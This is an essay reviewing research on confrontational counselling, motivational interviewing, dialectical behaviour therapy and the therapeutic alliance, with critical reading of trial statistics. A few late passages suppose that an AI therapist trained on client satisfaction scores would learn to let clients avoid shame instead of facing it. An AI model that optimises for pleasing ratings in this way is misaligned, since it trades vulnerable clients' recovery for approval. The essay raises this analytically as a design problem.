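The best-known evidence comes from Miller, Benefield and Tonigan (1993), in *Enhancing motivation for change in problem drinking*. They offered 42 problem drinkers a two-session checkup, in which a counselor went over the client's assessment results. They randomly assigned each person to an immediate checkup in a confrontational style, an immediate checkup in a client-centered style, or a waiting list. The same counselors used both styles. Miller and Rose explain in *Toward a Theory of Motivational Interviewing* (2009) that in the confrontational style, the counselors tried to persuade clients to change and challenged any resistance as it arose. In the client-centered style,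 they listened, reflected back what they had heard and drew out the client's own concerns.

The researchers then coded audiotapes of the sessions, counting what counselors and clients did. Clients in the client-centered group resisted about half as much and argued for changing about twice as often. Because clients were assigned to groups at random, the counselors' style must have caused most of this difference. An earlier study by Gerald Patterson and Marion Forgatch found the same effect within single sessions. Clients resisted more when the therapist switched to directing them and less when the therapist went back to listening.

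The results for drinking are less clear. Clients in the client-centered group cut their drinking by 69 percent and those in the confrontational group by 41 percent, but the difference was not statistically significant. If the three groups were equal in size, each had 14 people, and a comparison that small can reliably detect only a gap of about 1.1 standard deviations or more. The trial therefore doesn't establish whether confrontation did any harm or whether the two styles work equally well.

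A more often quoted figure from the study is the correlation of 0.65 between how much a counselor confronted a client and how much that client was drinking a year later. The researchers randomly assigned the counseling style, but they did not assign the number of confrontations in a session. That number depended partly on the client, because counselors using the confrontational style were supposed to challenge resistance whenever they met it.

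Confrontation could perfectly predict how much clients drink later without affecting it. Suppose clients who want to cut down each argue with the counselor 5 times and have 10 drinks a week a year later, while reluctant clients each argue 20 times and have 40. A counselor who challenges every argument will confront the first group 5 times each and the second 20, so the clients confronted more will also drink more. In the actual trial, clients who resisted more did drink more 6, 12 and 24 months later. Their reluctance alone could explain this, but so could confrontation, if it made them resist and resisting made them less likely to change.

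The size of the correlation is also uncertain. Even if the calculation included all 42 clients, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.43 to 0.80. Of the counselor behaviors the researchers coded, only confrontation stood out, and a correlation singled out because it stands out tends to look stronger than it is.

### Other trials, and groups without addicts

White and Miller reviewed four decades of research and found no persuasive evidence that confrontation helps people with addictions. In a trial of 137 older veterans in Texas, patients in a program with empathic staff were more than twice as likely to be abstinent after a year as patients in one that confronted them with their failures. In another trial, four times as many patients dropped out of a confrontational group as dropped out of a behavioral one. When researchers showed patients films of themselves drunk, 56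 percent dropped out, compared with 10 percent of a control group. Adding eight weeks of confrontational group therapy made no overall difference among 100 offenders, but those with low self-esteem reoffended more often if they had received it.

Confrontation by relatives also did poorly. Vernon Johnson, a clergyman, had taught families to stage a surprise meeting at which they told the drinker what the drinking had done to them. In a trial with 130 relatives and friends, 70 percent of those who prepared for such a meeting decided not to hold it. About 21 percent of the drinkers whose relatives or friends prepared for a meeting entered treatment, compared with 64 percent when they learned behavioral methods.

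Miller has a stake in this debate, because he developed motivational interviewing, the main alternative to confrontation. The review also doesn't combine the trials statistically. Many were small, and several compared confrontation with another active treatment, so finding no difference doesn't mean confrontation was useless. But if it were as necessary as its defenders believed, at least a few of these trials should have clearly favored it.

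The review does mention one favorable result, from Romania. Patients who watched recordings of their own delirium from alcohol withdrawal, while someone explained the symptoms, relapsed less than patients who did not. This evidence is weak because the lead researcher both gave the treatment and collected the follow-up data, knowing who was in which group. Still, White and Miller think such a viewing may work differently from an attack, because a person can face an unpleasant fact without anyone shouting at them.

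Shame can fail to change behavior even when nobody shouts. American courts often send drunk drivers to hear panels of people whose lives a drunk driver has devastated. When judges assigned offenders to these panels at random, attendance made no difference to reoffending among first offenders, and repeat offenders who attended were more likely to offend again. In interviews as they left, they generally said they felt embarrassed, humiliated and guilty, but those feelings did not mean that the panel was working.

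Some of the earliest data on harm come from encounter groups rather than addiction treatment. These groups, popular in the 1960s and 1970s, promised personal growth through frank and emotional exchanges. Morton Lieberman, Irvin Yalom and Matthew Miles (1973) compared groups whose leaders had different styles. According to White and Miller, the styles differed little in their benefits, but aggressive, confrontational leaders produced an unusually high number of harmful outcomes. The comparison can't fully separate the effects of a style from those of the person who chose it, but it suggests that the harm was not limited to people with addictions.

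### Motivational interviewing and what clients say

Motivational interviewing tries to have the client, rather than the counselor, make the case for change. Polcin's *Reexamining confrontation and motivational interviewing* describes it as largely a reaction against attempts to break down denial. A questionnaire in *Measuring a motivational interviewing practice orientation in criminal justice practitioners* presents a man of 22 who wants to stay sober but can only afford to live with his brother, who drinks all the time. A confrontational reply warns him about the penalty for using again and adds that "your brother is not going to be doing your time for you." A motivational interviewing reply begins "Part of you really wants to stay clean" and then acknowledges that living with his brother makes this hard. He could easily respond to the first by defending himself and to the second by explaining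 why he wants to stay clean.

Magill, Apodaca and colleagues (2018), in *A Meta-Analysis of Motivational Interviewing Process*, pooled 36 studies, most of them about alcohol or drugs, with 3,025 participants in total. Counselor behaviors that motivational interviewing discourages, such as confronting, warning and giving unwanted advice, correlated at 0.16 with "sustain talk", which is clients' statements against changing. Sustain talk correlated at 0.19 with worse outcomes. Magill and colleagues conclude that these counselor behaviors do harm.

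That conclusion is stronger than the data support. If sustain talk were the only route from confrontation to drinking, the two would correlate at 0.16 × 0.19, or about 0.03, far below the 0.65 from 1993. The behaviors that the method recommends, such as reflective listening, correlated even more strongly with sustain talk (r = 0.40), so the same reasoning would count against them. Magill and colleagues reply that good counselors bring out both sides of a client's ambivalence, and that the balance between the two matters. Counselors who used a larger share of recommended behaviors heard a slightly larger share of change talk (r = 0.11), and clients with a larger share of change talk later reduced their risky behavior somewhat more (r = 0.16).

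These studies also provide little evidence about the hot seat, because their counselors were trained and supervised and rarely confronted anyone. Later work has continued to focus on sustain talk, which is a client's talk against change. *Temporal pathways of change in two randomized controlled trials* linked better outcomes among harmful drinkers in a trial in Goa, India, to less sustain talk, but not to more talk in favor of change. *Use of the Dynamic Systems Development Method to Inform Technology-Assisted Motivational Interviewing* (2026) describes the overall effects of motivational interviewing on substance use as small to moderate, and variable.

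Research on counselor empathy gives another reason to expect the figure of 0.65 to shrink. In an early study by Miller and two co-workers, the empathy of nine counselors correlated at 0.82 with how their clients were drinking six months later, but the pooled studies did not support a direct link between empathy and outcome. Counselors in later trials may have been too similar for their differences to matter, but the first estimate may also have been far too high.

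### Confrontation that people found helpful

*How does motivational interviewing work?*, from Drug and Alcohol Findings, describes a study in which Theresa Moyers, Miller and a colleague analyzed recordings of counselors with real clients. Overall, clients cooperated and opened up about equally whether or not their counselor confronted them, warned them or gave unwanted advice. But when the counselor was warm, empathic and socially skilled, these behaviors were associated with more engagement. One possible reason is that such counselors seemed honest because they openly expressed real concern.

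The study didn't test whether the clients drank less afterwards. Skilled counselors seldom broke the rules, and they may have done so only with clients who could tolerate it. Drug and Alcohol Findings warns against reading the result as permission for shaming or sarcasm.

Clients also differ in reactance, the tendency to push back when someone seems to be limiting their freedom. In 2005 Mitchell Karno and Richard Longabaugh reported that clients high in reactance drank more after treatment if their therapist had been directive, but clients low in reactance did not. A counselor who judged confrontation by how well it went with low-reactance clients would therefore misjudge how it affects the others.

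Douglas Polcin studied confrontation in daily life. *Who receives confrontation in recovery houses* (2009) covers 323 people who were moving into shared homes for people in recovery. Eighty percent had received at least one confrontational statement, most often from family or friends. They generally experienced it as supportive, whoever it came from. People with heavier substance use were among those who found it most helpful.

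These are opinions about confrontation from people who had gone on to seek help. Anyone whom confrontation had driven away from help would not have been moving into a recovery house. The people who had been confronted also had more recent substance use and more severe family and psychiatric problems than the others. Relatives apparently confront the people who worry them most, a difficulty that also affects the 1993 correlation.

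### The hot seat and the bus ride

The woman on the bus chose the ride, which tests her prediction that she will faint. If she panics, her therapist thinks no less of her. A patient on the hot seat may have had no choice, and if he fears contempt, the group confirms his fear. After the group members list his defects, he also has to eat dinner with them.

People joined encounter groups voluntarily and some were still harmed, so choosing to take part doesn't by itself make a confrontational session safe. Threats to a person's standing are not always harmful, however. For example, when a therapist arranges a real rejection for a client with social anxiety, the client has agreed to it and knows its purpose.

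White and Miller report no session ratings from the trials they reviewed, but a low rating after the hot seat would have been a correct warning. On the Session Rating Scale, a frightened woman on a bus can honestly mark 10 for feeling respected and understood, but a man whose group has just called him a liar probably can't. Arguments during sessions, which alliance researchers would class as open ruptures, and high dropout were already signs of the same problem. Counselors saw both and attributed them to denial.

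An AI therapist trained on honest ratings of confrontational sessions would have learned to stop attacking people, but honest ratings would have been hard to get. Nothing a member revealed in Synanon's Game was confidential, and a patient whose job or freedom depended on the staff's report had good reason to give a session the maximum score of 40.

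## Validation and pressure to change in dialectical behavior therapy

A therapist can fail clients by pushing too little as well as too much. The psychologist Marsha Linehan ran into both problems after she began using the standard behavior therapy of the 1970s with people who repeatedly attempted suicide or injured themselves. Many had borderline personality disorder, a condition of intense, fast-changing emotions, unstable relationships and impulsive acts. Linehan assumed that people who wanted to die lacked the skills to solve the problems behind their suffering, so she tried to teach them those skills.

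Dimeff and Linehan (2008) write in *Dialectical Behavior Therapy for Substance Abusers* that many patients were so sensitive to criticism that pushing them to change made them shut down, storm out or, occasionally, attack the therapist. But when therapists encouraged them to accept and tolerate what distressed them, the patients felt that the therapists were ignoring or minimizing their suffering, and they became enraged or lost hope.

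Patients experienced both approaches as invalidation, the message that their reactions are wrong or don't matter. Linehan's solution was dialectical behavior therapy (DBT), which combines acceptance with change; "dialectical" refers to reconciling opposites. Clients have individual therapy and a skills class every week and can phone their therapist for coaching in between. The therapists also meet weekly to support one another. Linehan based this design on clinical experience with very distressed people, not on an experiment.

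### Six levels of validation

To validate a reaction is to tell the person that it makes sense, which doesn't require approving of what they did. Linehan distinguishes six levels. Suppose a woman who had been off heroin for three weeks used it again on Saturday, after her sister told her on the phone that she was a bad mother. Her therapist could validate her reaction to the call in any of these ways:

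| Level | What the therapist does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pays close attention | Puts the notes aside and asks what happened |
| 2 | Reflects back what she said | "You felt humiliated." |
| 3 | Puts into words what she hasn't said | "Maybe part of you was afraid she was right." |
| 4 | Explains the reaction by her past or her biology | "You heard that all through childhood, so of course it hit hard." |
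| 5 | Explains it by the present situation | "Anyone would be hurt if their sister said that." |
| 6 | Responds genuinely, as an equal | "Ouch. I'd have wanted to hang up." |

None of these replies approves of using heroin. Dimeff and Linehan's therapists ask patients in the first session to stop using drugs immediately, and they present any further use as a disaster to avoid. If a patient uses anyway, they treat the lapse as a problem to solve and try to stop her from concluding that she has failed and might as well keep using.

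### Moving between comfort and pressure

DBT takes its methods of change mostly from behavior therapy. In a behavior analysis, the therapist and client go step by step through what happened before and after the problem behavior. In the skills class, clients learn mindfulness and how to manage emotions, get through distress without making things worse, and ask for things or say no. Exposure can mean staying with an emotion such as shame instead of escaping it.

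Therapists also manage contingencies, the consequences that make a behavior more or less likely. Psychiatric Times' *Dialectical Behavior Therapy for Patients Dually Diagnosed With Borderline Personality Disorder* suggests that patients who are doing well may find extra sessions rewarding. For clients who drift in and out of treatment, *Identifying Mechanisms of Change in Dialectical Behavior Therapy for Substance Use Disorders* (Kwon, 2025) gives shorter sessions as an example of a reward for attending.

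Suppose the woman arrives on Monday wanting to talk about her sister rather than the heroin. Psychiatric Times warns that a therapist who insists on discussing the lapse may reach an impasse, and recommends looking for a connection between the two topics. Here the connection is easy to find. The therapist says that anyone would be hurt by such a call, then asks what she did after she hung up. She says she told herself she had already failed as a mother, and scrolled to her old dealer's number. Then she looks at the door and asks to stop.

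The therapist answers, "I can see how ashamed you are, and it makes sense to want to get away from that. Stay with it for another minute. What else could you have done with the phone in your hand?" The patient says she could have called the therapist. The therapist asks her to delete the dealer's number now, and she does. The therapist then asks how long she is certain she can stay off heroin. She says until tomorrow night, so they agree to speak then and renew the promise. Dimeff and Linehan accept a commitment as short as five minutes if the patient is sure of keeping it.

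The balance between validation and pressure to change shifts over time. According to Psychiatric Times, the first several sessions with drug users include a lot of validation and less pressure for immediate change than standard DBT. After that, the balance depends on what seems useful at the moment. This flexibility makes sense in the clinic but makes the theory hard to test, because a therapist can explain almost any failure by saying the balance was wrong.

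### Immediate effects of a validating reply

The experimental evidence that invalidation upsets people is clearer than the evidence that validation calms them. *The who and what of validation* (2022) describes a study in which Chad Shenk and Alan Fruzzetti gave undergraduates stressful math tasks along with validating or invalidating feedback. Students who received invalidating feedback felt worse as the tasks went on, and their heart rates rose. Among those who received validating feedback, heart rates fell and mood did not change significantly. But comparing these two groups can't show whether validation helped or merely did no harm. Another experiment added a neutral reply and found that validation did no better, while invalidation again raised heart rates.

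Validation can make a conversation more pleasant. In a study of interviews with physicians about back pain, people who received validating replies reported less pain and frustration and were more satisfied with the interview. Ohio State News' *The power of validation in helping people stay positive* describes experiments in which students recalled something that had made them furious, and a researcher gave either validating replies, such as "Of course you'd be angry about that", or invalidating ones. According to the headline, validation helped the students stay positive. The students had no problem behavior to work on, so the experiments could not show whether validation made change easier.

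The effect of validation may also depend on the emotion. In the main experiment of *The who and what of validation*, 126 students imagined being rejected by their mother or embarrassing themselves in a job interview. A computer then told them that either 90 percent or 10 percent of other people had reported the same strongest emotion. Students who generally had more trouble managing their emotions improved more than others when the 90 percent message validated shame or sadness, but less than others when it validated fear. Perhaps frightened people who hear that nearly everyone else was frightened conclude that there was something to fear. However, the researchers ran several tests without correcting for multiple comparisons, and a statistic on a screen is a poor substitute for a therapist's understanding.

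Studies of real therapy suggest that clients feel better after validation. Benitez, Cheavens and colleagues (2019), in *The within-person effects of validation and invalidation on in-session changes in affect*, followed 52 clients from the third to the seventh session. Clients had fewer negative emotions after sessions in which they felt more validated than usual. The link was stronger in clients with more features of borderline personality disorder. But clients reported both the validation and their mood, and a client who leaves in a good mood may remember the therapist as more understanding.

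Researchers at a DBT training clinic avoided part of this problem by coding therapists' replies in 121 sessions with 35 clients. The total amount of validation was unrelated to changes in the clients' emotions. More frequent use of the higher levels of validation was associated with better mood, but level 4, which explains a client's reaction in terms of their past, was associated with more negative emotion. That could be because therapists bring up the past when clients are already upset, or because clients find it upsetting to hear about a painful childhood.

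### A year of validation with less pressure

In *Dialectical behavior therapy versus comprehensive validation therapy plus 12-step* (2002), Linehan's team randomly assigned 23 women with heroin dependence and borderline personality disorder to a year of DBT or a year of comprehensive validation therapy plus a 12-step program. In validation therapy, therapists used DBT's main methods of acceptance without directly working on change. All the women received LAAM, a long-acting replacement for heroin, and gave urine samples three times a week.

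| | DBT | Validation therapy plus 12-step |
|---|---|---|
| Women who started | 11 | 12 |
| Stayed for the whole year | 64% | 100% |
| Opioid use in the last four months of treatment | Stayed down | Rose |
| Opioid-positive urine tests four months after treatment | 27% | 33% |
| Accuracy of women's own reports of opioid use | Higher | Lower |

Opioid use and psychiatric symptoms fell from their starting levels in both groups. Everyone in the validation group was still attending when their drug use began to rise again. A woman has good reason to keep seeing a therapist who understands her, whether or not she is using heroin. But if they never discuss the dealer's number in her phone, she may be no better prepared to avoid using after her sister's next call. The medication may also have caused much of the early improvement in both groups, which would have hidden any weakness in validation therapy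 for months.

Survivor bias is another possible explanation. Suppose four women in each group were going to relapse and test positive 75 percent of the time, while the others would test positive 15 percent of the time. The validation group, which kept all twelve women, would average 35 percent. If the four in DBT left and stopped giving samples, the remaining seven would average 15 percent, even though the two treatments had worked equally well.

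The trial, with 23 women, is too small to settle the matter. The difference in retention comes from four women who left, all from the DBT group. If the choice of therapy had no effect on who left, this would still happen about 4 times in 100. Kwon suggests that DBT may have better long-term effects, but the 27 and 33 percent at follow-up are too close to support that. 12-step programs push for abstinence too, so the trial doesn't quite compare pressure with comfort.

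The difference in honesty may matter most to anyone who relies on questionnaires. DBT treats a lapse as something to analyze, which may make it easier to admit. A woman in validation therapy who values her therapist's kindness above all may not want to disappoint the therapist. If the inaccurate reports mostly left out drug use, as seems likely, judging the treatments by the women's answers would have made validation therapy look better than it was.

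Pressure to change does not always lead more patients to drop out. In an earlier trial of 28 women, which Kwon summarizes, 36 percent dropped out of DBT, the same share as in the 2002 trial, but 73 percent dropped out of the usual treatment in the community. Elizabeth McCauley and colleagues (2018) compared DBT with supportive therapy in adolescents at high risk of suicide. According to DBT-LBC, which certifies DBT therapists, those in DBT attended more sessions and were more likely to complete treatment. MDedge, a medical news site, reported that 65 of 72 adolescents in DBT made no suicide attempt during treatment, compared with 51 of 65 in supportive therapy. The advantage was less clear a year later. In both trials, DBT retained more patients than the comparison treatment, the opposite of the pattern in the 2002 trial and in PTSD trials, where fewer patients left the supportive treatment.

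A larger trial, with 125 people, compared DBT for opioid dependence with drug counseling instead of validation therapy. Opioid use fell in both groups, but depression and anxiety fell more with DBT. *WADD-SEPD Consensus on Psychological Treatment of Dual Disorders II*, an expert consensus published in 2026, still prefers DBT for people with both borderline personality disorder and a substance use disorder, but acknowledges that there are only a few studies.

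### Taking DBT apart

Linehan, Korslund and colleagues (2015), in *Dialectical Behavior Therapy for High Suicide Risk*, tested which parts of DBT matter. They randomly assigned 99 women with borderline personality disorder and recent self-harm to three groups of 33. One group had standard DBT for a year. Another had the skills class plus a case manager who helped with practical problems and crises. The third had individual DBT, in which therapists were not allowed to teach DBT skills, plus an activity group with drawing, movies and outings.

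The number of suicide attempts did not differ significantly between the groups, possibly because every therapist and case manager had training in Linehan's protocol for managing suicide risk. The researchers took this precaution because they expected standard DBT to work best. Among women who injured themselves without suicidal intent, those without skills training did so more often during the treatment year. Their depression also improved more slowly, but they caught up during the following year. An evaluation at the end of treatment would therefore have exaggerated the lasting benefit of the skills class for depression.

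Dropout was 24 percent in standard DBT, 39 percent in skills training with a case manager, and 48 percent in individual therapy without skills training. Standard DBT had the lowest rate even under the strictest rule, which counted a woman as a dropout if she missed four weeks in a row of either individual sessions or the skills class. The typical woman in standard DBT attended 32 skills classes, while the typical woman in individual therapy without skills training went to the activity group only six times. These results show that a demanding class doesn't necessarily drive people away, but they don't prove that women preferred a class with homework to a group that offered movies, because the activity group was optional.

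The trial tested the effects of skills training and individual therapy, but it did not separate validation from pressure to change. Therapists in the third group validated their clients and pushed them to change, but could only help clients use skills they already had. The slower improvement in this group suggests that pressure works better when someone also teaches the client what to do. With 33 women per group, the trial could reliably detect only differences of about half a standard deviation or more, and high dropout further reduced its statistical power. In Psychiatric News' *Various DBT Interventions Reduce Suicide Risk*, Linehan said the findings needed replication in a larger population, but that she would still advise therapists to include both individual therapy and skills training.

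None of these trials varied the order of validation and pressure to change. Researchers could test the effect of order by giving every client the same validation and the same requests for change, and randomly assigning which came first. Until then, the advice to begin with validation rests mainly on clinical experience. Kwon's analysis gives that advice some indirect support, since a stronger therapeutic alliance predicted less opioid use in DBT, but the data did not support the causal chain Kwon had proposed.

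### Scoring a validating sentence

In the session above, the therapist told the woman that it makes sense to want to get away from shame, then asked her to stay with the feeling and work out what to do next time. Following the first remark with "Let's leave Saturday alone today" would also have been kind, but it would have rewarded her for escaping, just as getting off the bus rewards someone with panic disorder.

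Suppose an AI therapist makes the validating remark in one reply and continues in the next, and clients score each reply by how much better it makes them feel. The remark gets the same score whichever reply follows, but offering to drop the subject would probably score higher than asking the client to stay with the shame. An AI trained on these scores would learn to help the client escape the shame, as with the comforting reply that lets a client off her next bus ride.

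An expert could instead score the replies for usefulness. When judging the request, the expert can consider that the earlier validation made it bearable. But to score the validating remark right after it is made, the expert has to guess what the AI will do next. The alternative is to wait and judge the two replies together. A rule that rewards all validation would avoid the guesswork, but it would give the AI the same points for helping the client avoid her shame as for helping her face it.

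## Session-by-session studies of alliance, symptoms and ruptures

The link between alliance and outcome extends well beyond DBT. In *The Alliance in Adult Psychotherapy*, Flückiger, Del Re and colleagues (2018) pooled 295 studies with more than 30,000 patients and found a correlation of 0.278 between the alliance and how well patients did. Earlier reviews of 26 to 190 studies had found correlations of 0.21 to 0.28. The correlation was almost the same for therapy over the internet, and only 2 percent of the 295 studies found a negative one.

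The correlation is dependable but modest. Its square is 0.077, so alliance and outcome share about 8 percent of their variation. In *How important is the therapeutic relationship?*, Kaiser (2025) translates this correlation into a 59 percent chance that someone with an above-average alliance will have an above-average outcome, compared with 50 percent if the two were unrelated.

Alliance ratings correlate with improvement, but training an AI therapist to raise them will help clients only if a better alliance causes that improvement.

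### Why alliance and improvement go together

A good alliance could help clients improve, since a client who trusts her therapist is more likely to try something that frightens her, such as riding a bus. But alliance and improvement would also be correlated if clients who were already improving came to think better of their therapists, or if some lasting trait made people both easier to work with and quicker to recover.

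An invented example shows how improvement alone could produce the correlation. Four clients start treatment with a PHQ-9 score of 18. Each client's alliance score, on a scale from 12 to 84, is 60 plus 2 points for every point her PHQ-9 score has fallen before session five. After that session, each client's PHQ-9 score falls by 2 more points.

| Client | PHQ-9 before session five | Alliance after session five | PHQ-9 at the end | Improvement after session five |
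|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 17 | 62 | 15 | 2 |
| Beth | 14 | 68 | 12 | 2 |
| Carla | 11 | 74 | 9 | 2 |
| Dana | 8 | 80 | 6 | 2 |

The alliance scores predict the final PHQ-9 scores perfectly, although the alliance had no effect on them. A researcher who looked only at symptom change after session five would find no relation and would not credit the alliance with the improvement. This check fails if clients keep improving, each at their own pace. Dana would then also improve most after session five, and her high alliance score would seem to have predicted it.

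Lasting traits are harder to rule out, because researchers can adjust only for what someone measured. Flückiger, Del Re and colleagues (2020) gathered 60 samples with 6,061 participants in *Assessing the Alliance–Outcome Association Adjusted for Patient Characteristics and Treatment Processes*. The original researchers had recorded patients' characteristics at intake or features of the treatment, such as the therapist's competence. The correlation between alliance and outcome stayed between 0.23 and 0.31 whether or not the analysis adjusted for these.

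One plausible trait is a client's readiness for therapy. *A multilevel meta-analysis of client and therapist predictors for alliance quality* (2025) reports that readiness correlates at 0.34 with the alliance that later develops. To explain the whole 0.278 correlation between alliance and outcome, readiness would have to correlate with outcome at about 0.82 (0.278 / 0.34). Hardly anything in psychotherapy predicts outcome that well, so readiness can explain at most part of the correlation. Several such traits together could explain more.

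### Comparing a client with herself

Researchers can get around lasting traits by looking for within-person effects, in this case whether a client's symptoms are lower than usual after a session in which the alliance was better than usual. Flückiger, Rubel and colleagues (2020), in *The reciprocal relationship between alliance and early treatment symptoms*, used a model that is roughly:

Sₜ₊₁ = β₀ + β₁Aₜ + β₂Sₜ + error

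Aₜ is the client's alliance rating after session t, and Sₜ is her symptom score just before that session. Both are measured from her own average, in units of her own standard deviation. Sₜ₊₁ is her symptom score one session later. The coefficient β₁ is the effect of interest, and β₂ adjusts for any good or bad spell she was already having. Psychologists call this a lagged model because the supposed cause comes one step before the effect.

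Suppose a client's alliance ratings average 66, with a standard deviation of 6, and today she gives a 72. Aₜ is then 1. If β₁ is −0.065 and her symptom score has a standard deviation of 3 points, the model predicts that next week's score will be about 0.2 points lower than if she had given a 66.

Falkenström, Finkel and colleagues (2017), in *Dynamic Models of Individual Change in Psychotherapy Process Research*, explain which alternative explanations such models can and can't exclude. Intelligence, temperament, the choice of therapist and the atmosphere of the clinic stay much the same from week to week, so they can't explain why a client does better after one session than after another. Changes in the client's life still can. A client who gets a new job on Monday may rate Tuesday's session generously and be less depressed the following week, both because of the job.

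Gradual trends also make these studies hard to interpret, because any two things that change steadily over the same months will be correlated, even if neither affects the other. Falkenström's team used records of patients in Swedish primary care to test how much this matters. When they removed each patient's straight-line trend, the estimated effect of alliance on next-session symptoms shrank by 64 percent in one model and 70 percent in another.

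It isn't obvious which estimate is better. If a good alliance reduces symptoms and lower symptoms improve the alliance, these effects will produce a trend by themselves, and removing that trend also removes part of the real effect. Falkenström and colleagues suggest reporting the larger estimate and using the smaller one to test whether the effect is robust. The alliance effect remained statistically significant in both models, but its size is uncertain by a factor of about three.

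### Effects in both directions

The largest analysis of this kind, by Flückiger and colleagues, covers the first seven sessions of treatment. They fitted the same model to session records from each of 17 studies, which included 5,350 patients in nine countries. When a patient's alliance was better than usual, lower symptoms than usual followed, and when symptoms were higher than usual, a worse alliance followed. *Intraindividual Dynamics Between Alliance and Symptom Severity in Long-Term Psychotherapy* (Volz, Jennissen and colleagues, 2021) found the same two effects in 650 patients who had up to 100 weekly sessions. The study measured alliance and symptoms every fifth session and estimated how the effects changed with the length of the interval. Both effects were strongest at an interval of about 40 sessions.

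| Records | Alliance to later symptoms | Symptoms to later alliance |
|---|---|---|
| First seven sessions, 17 studies | −0.065, over about a week | −0.148, over about 50 minutes |
| Long-term therapy, 650 patients | −0.19, over about 40 sessions | −0.47, over about 40 sessions |

In both sets of records, symptoms seem to affect the alliance more than the alliance affects symptoms. For the early sessions, the timing of the ratings favors this result. Patients reported their symptoms just before a session and rated the alliance just after it, but the alliance's effect on symptoms was measured a week later, when it could have faded. The long-term study compares the two effects over equal intervals and still finds the effect of symptoms more than twice as large. In each study the patient supplied both ratings, so a low mood could have led the patient to rate the alliance as worse and the symptoms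 as more severe.

These results matter for treatments that temporarily make people feel worse. Some women's PTSD symptoms rose when they began working on the traumatic memory. If the early-session figure applies to them, a one-standard-deviation rise in symptoms would lower that day's alliance rating by about 0.15 standard deviations, even if the therapist did everything right. For a client whose ratings have a standard deviation of 6, that is less than one point. A temporary setback would therefore bias the rating against the treatment, but only slightly on average.

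The bias may be larger for the clients who depend most on the relationship. *In Search of Lost Time* (Wester, Koch and colleagues, 2025) analyzed 1,413 patients at a university clinic. The more strongly a patient's symptoms responded to the alliance, the more their view of the alliance suffered when their symptoms worsened. In the 17 studies, the alliance helped less when patients had severe symptoms and more when they started with a good alliance.

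The timing of a rating also matters, because clients may rate the alliance higher just after a session than just before the next one. Flückiger and colleagues describe a study by Miriam Weiss, Yogev Kivity and Jonathan Huppert of cognitive behavioral therapy for panic disorder, in which patients rated the alliance before and after each session. Their ratings rose during sessions and fell again between them.

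A good alliance may also improve later session ratings more than it improves clients' later health. Rilveria (2026), in *Whose alliance shapes whose appraisal?*, followed 54 pairs of Filipino clients and therapists for eight to ten sessions. A stronger alliance than usual predicted a better rating of the next session's quality, but the evidence for an effect on how ill the client seemed was weaker. With so few pairs, the study could easily have missed a small effect on severity.

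All these models need questionnaires that can detect small changes within a person, which is difficult if scores bunch near the top of the scale. In *Evaluation of assessment instruments for working alliance in psychological interventions with adolescents*, Martins, Jolić Marjanović and colleagues (2025), including Falkenström, reviewed 47 studies and found almost no evidence about how much of a change in score is measurement error. Nobody can therefore be very confident that a 3-point drop in a teenager's rating reflects a real change. The review does not test whether the alliance affects outcome.

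### When more sessions do harm

An experiment would establish cause better than any lagged model, but researchers would need a way to improve the alliance for some clients and not others. Kaiser describes first attempts in which therapists adopted either a warm or a neutral style. Clients rated the alliance equally high in both groups, so researchers could not study the effects of a difference in alliance.

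In *Psychological treatments for early psychosis can be beneficial or harmful*, Goldsmith, Lewis and colleagues (2015) reanalyzed a trial of 308 people in a first or second episode of psychosis, a state in which people lose touch with reality. The trial had randomly assigned them to cognitive behavioral therapy, supportive counseling or routine care alone. Among those offered therapy, the researchers estimated how the effect of each additional session on symptoms 18 months later depended on the quality of the alliance.

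Each session lowered the symptom score by 2.9 points at the best possible alliance score, 7, and raised it by 7.7 points at the worst, 0. Under the model's assumption that this effect changes linearly with alliance, sessions have no effect on symptoms at a score of about 5.1. On this estimate, a patient who thinks only moderately well of the therapist would be better off with fewer sessions.

The method relies on instrumental variables, which affect the outcome only through the treatment a person gets. Random assignment is a natural choice, but random assignment alone can't separate the effect of the sessions from that of the alliance, so Goldsmith and colleagues combined it with patients' education, initial severity, treatment center and length of untreated illness. They had to assume that these changed the benefit of therapy only by changing the number of sessions or the alliance. That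 is a strong assumption, because a better-educated patient might learn more from the same session with an equally trusted therapist.

Alliance scores were missing for 45 percent of the treated patients, and the estimate of harm is very imprecise, plausibly anywhere from 1 to 14 points per session. The trial is still the best evidence that low ratings deserve attention and that a very poor alliance is a reason to change something.

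Kaiser points to Dutch PTSD clinics that give patients a different therapist at every session, apparently with good results, so clients may not need a long relationship with one therapist. Agreement on the tasks may be enough in a treatment where the tasks produce most of the benefit.

### Withdrawal and confrontation

Averaging across many sessions hides ruptures in the alliance, when client and therapist stop working together on the goals or tasks of therapy, or the bond between them is strained. In *Alliance Ruptures and Psychotherapy Outcomes*, Babl, Gómez Penedo and colleagues (2026) distinguish withdrawal, in which one person moves away from the other or the work, from confrontation, in which one person moves against the other or the work.

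Suppose the therapist proposes a second bus ride. A client who withdraws might say "Sure, whatever you think is best" and start talking about her sister's wedding. A client who confronts might say that the first ride was pointless and that the therapist has no idea what panic is like. Confrontation is more unpleasant for the therapist, but it makes the problem obvious.

Researchers can look for ruptures directly. In one questionnaire, people report after each session whether there was any tension, misunderstanding, conflict or disagreement, and how upset they felt about it. Trained observers can also check recordings using the Rupture Resolution Rating System (3RS), which lists the signs of each type of rupture. An indirect method, which takes less work, is to treat a sudden drop in a client's alliance score as a rupture. According to Babl's team, this tends to miss withdrawal, and it misses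 ruptures that the client and therapist repaired before the session ended.

Clients who withdraw, for example by changing the subject, may also hide the problem on a questionnaire, and could well rate the session 39 out of 40. Flückiger and colleagues note that people who see themselves as too friendly may report a strong alliance because it seems polite.

On average, ruptures are associated with worse outcomes. Babl and colleagues found a correlation of −0.21 in studies that measured ruptures directly, but only four studies, with 301 clients in total, reported the figures they needed. In one of the four, a study of 44 young people with borderline personality disorder, ruptures in session fifteen were associated with less improvement in the disorder's symptoms but more improvement in dealings with other people. Perhaps some of them had learned to say that they disagreed, though in such a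 small sample the result could also be chance.

### Does repairing a rupture help?

To repair a rupture, the therapist usually has to stop what they and the client were doing. *Responding to Key Process Markers as a Focus of Psychotherapy Training* lists three core steps: inviting the client to talk about the problem between them, exploring and validating how the client experienced it, and accepting at least part of the responsibility. The 3RS adds several more practical options, such as clearing up a misunderstanding, explaining the reason for an exercise again, or changing the exercise.

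The 2018 review describes a small but important disagreement in a therapy session for generalized anxiety. The client called his thought diary "damned silly stuff". The therapist acknowledged that it was hard work and asked whether he meant the diary or the thoughts in it. The client said he feared what an honest look at his wilder side might lead to, and that he was no longer sure about discussing the diary with his wife. The therapist suggested taking this in steps. The therapist would have missed the client's fear by either insisting on the homework or giving up on the diary straight away.

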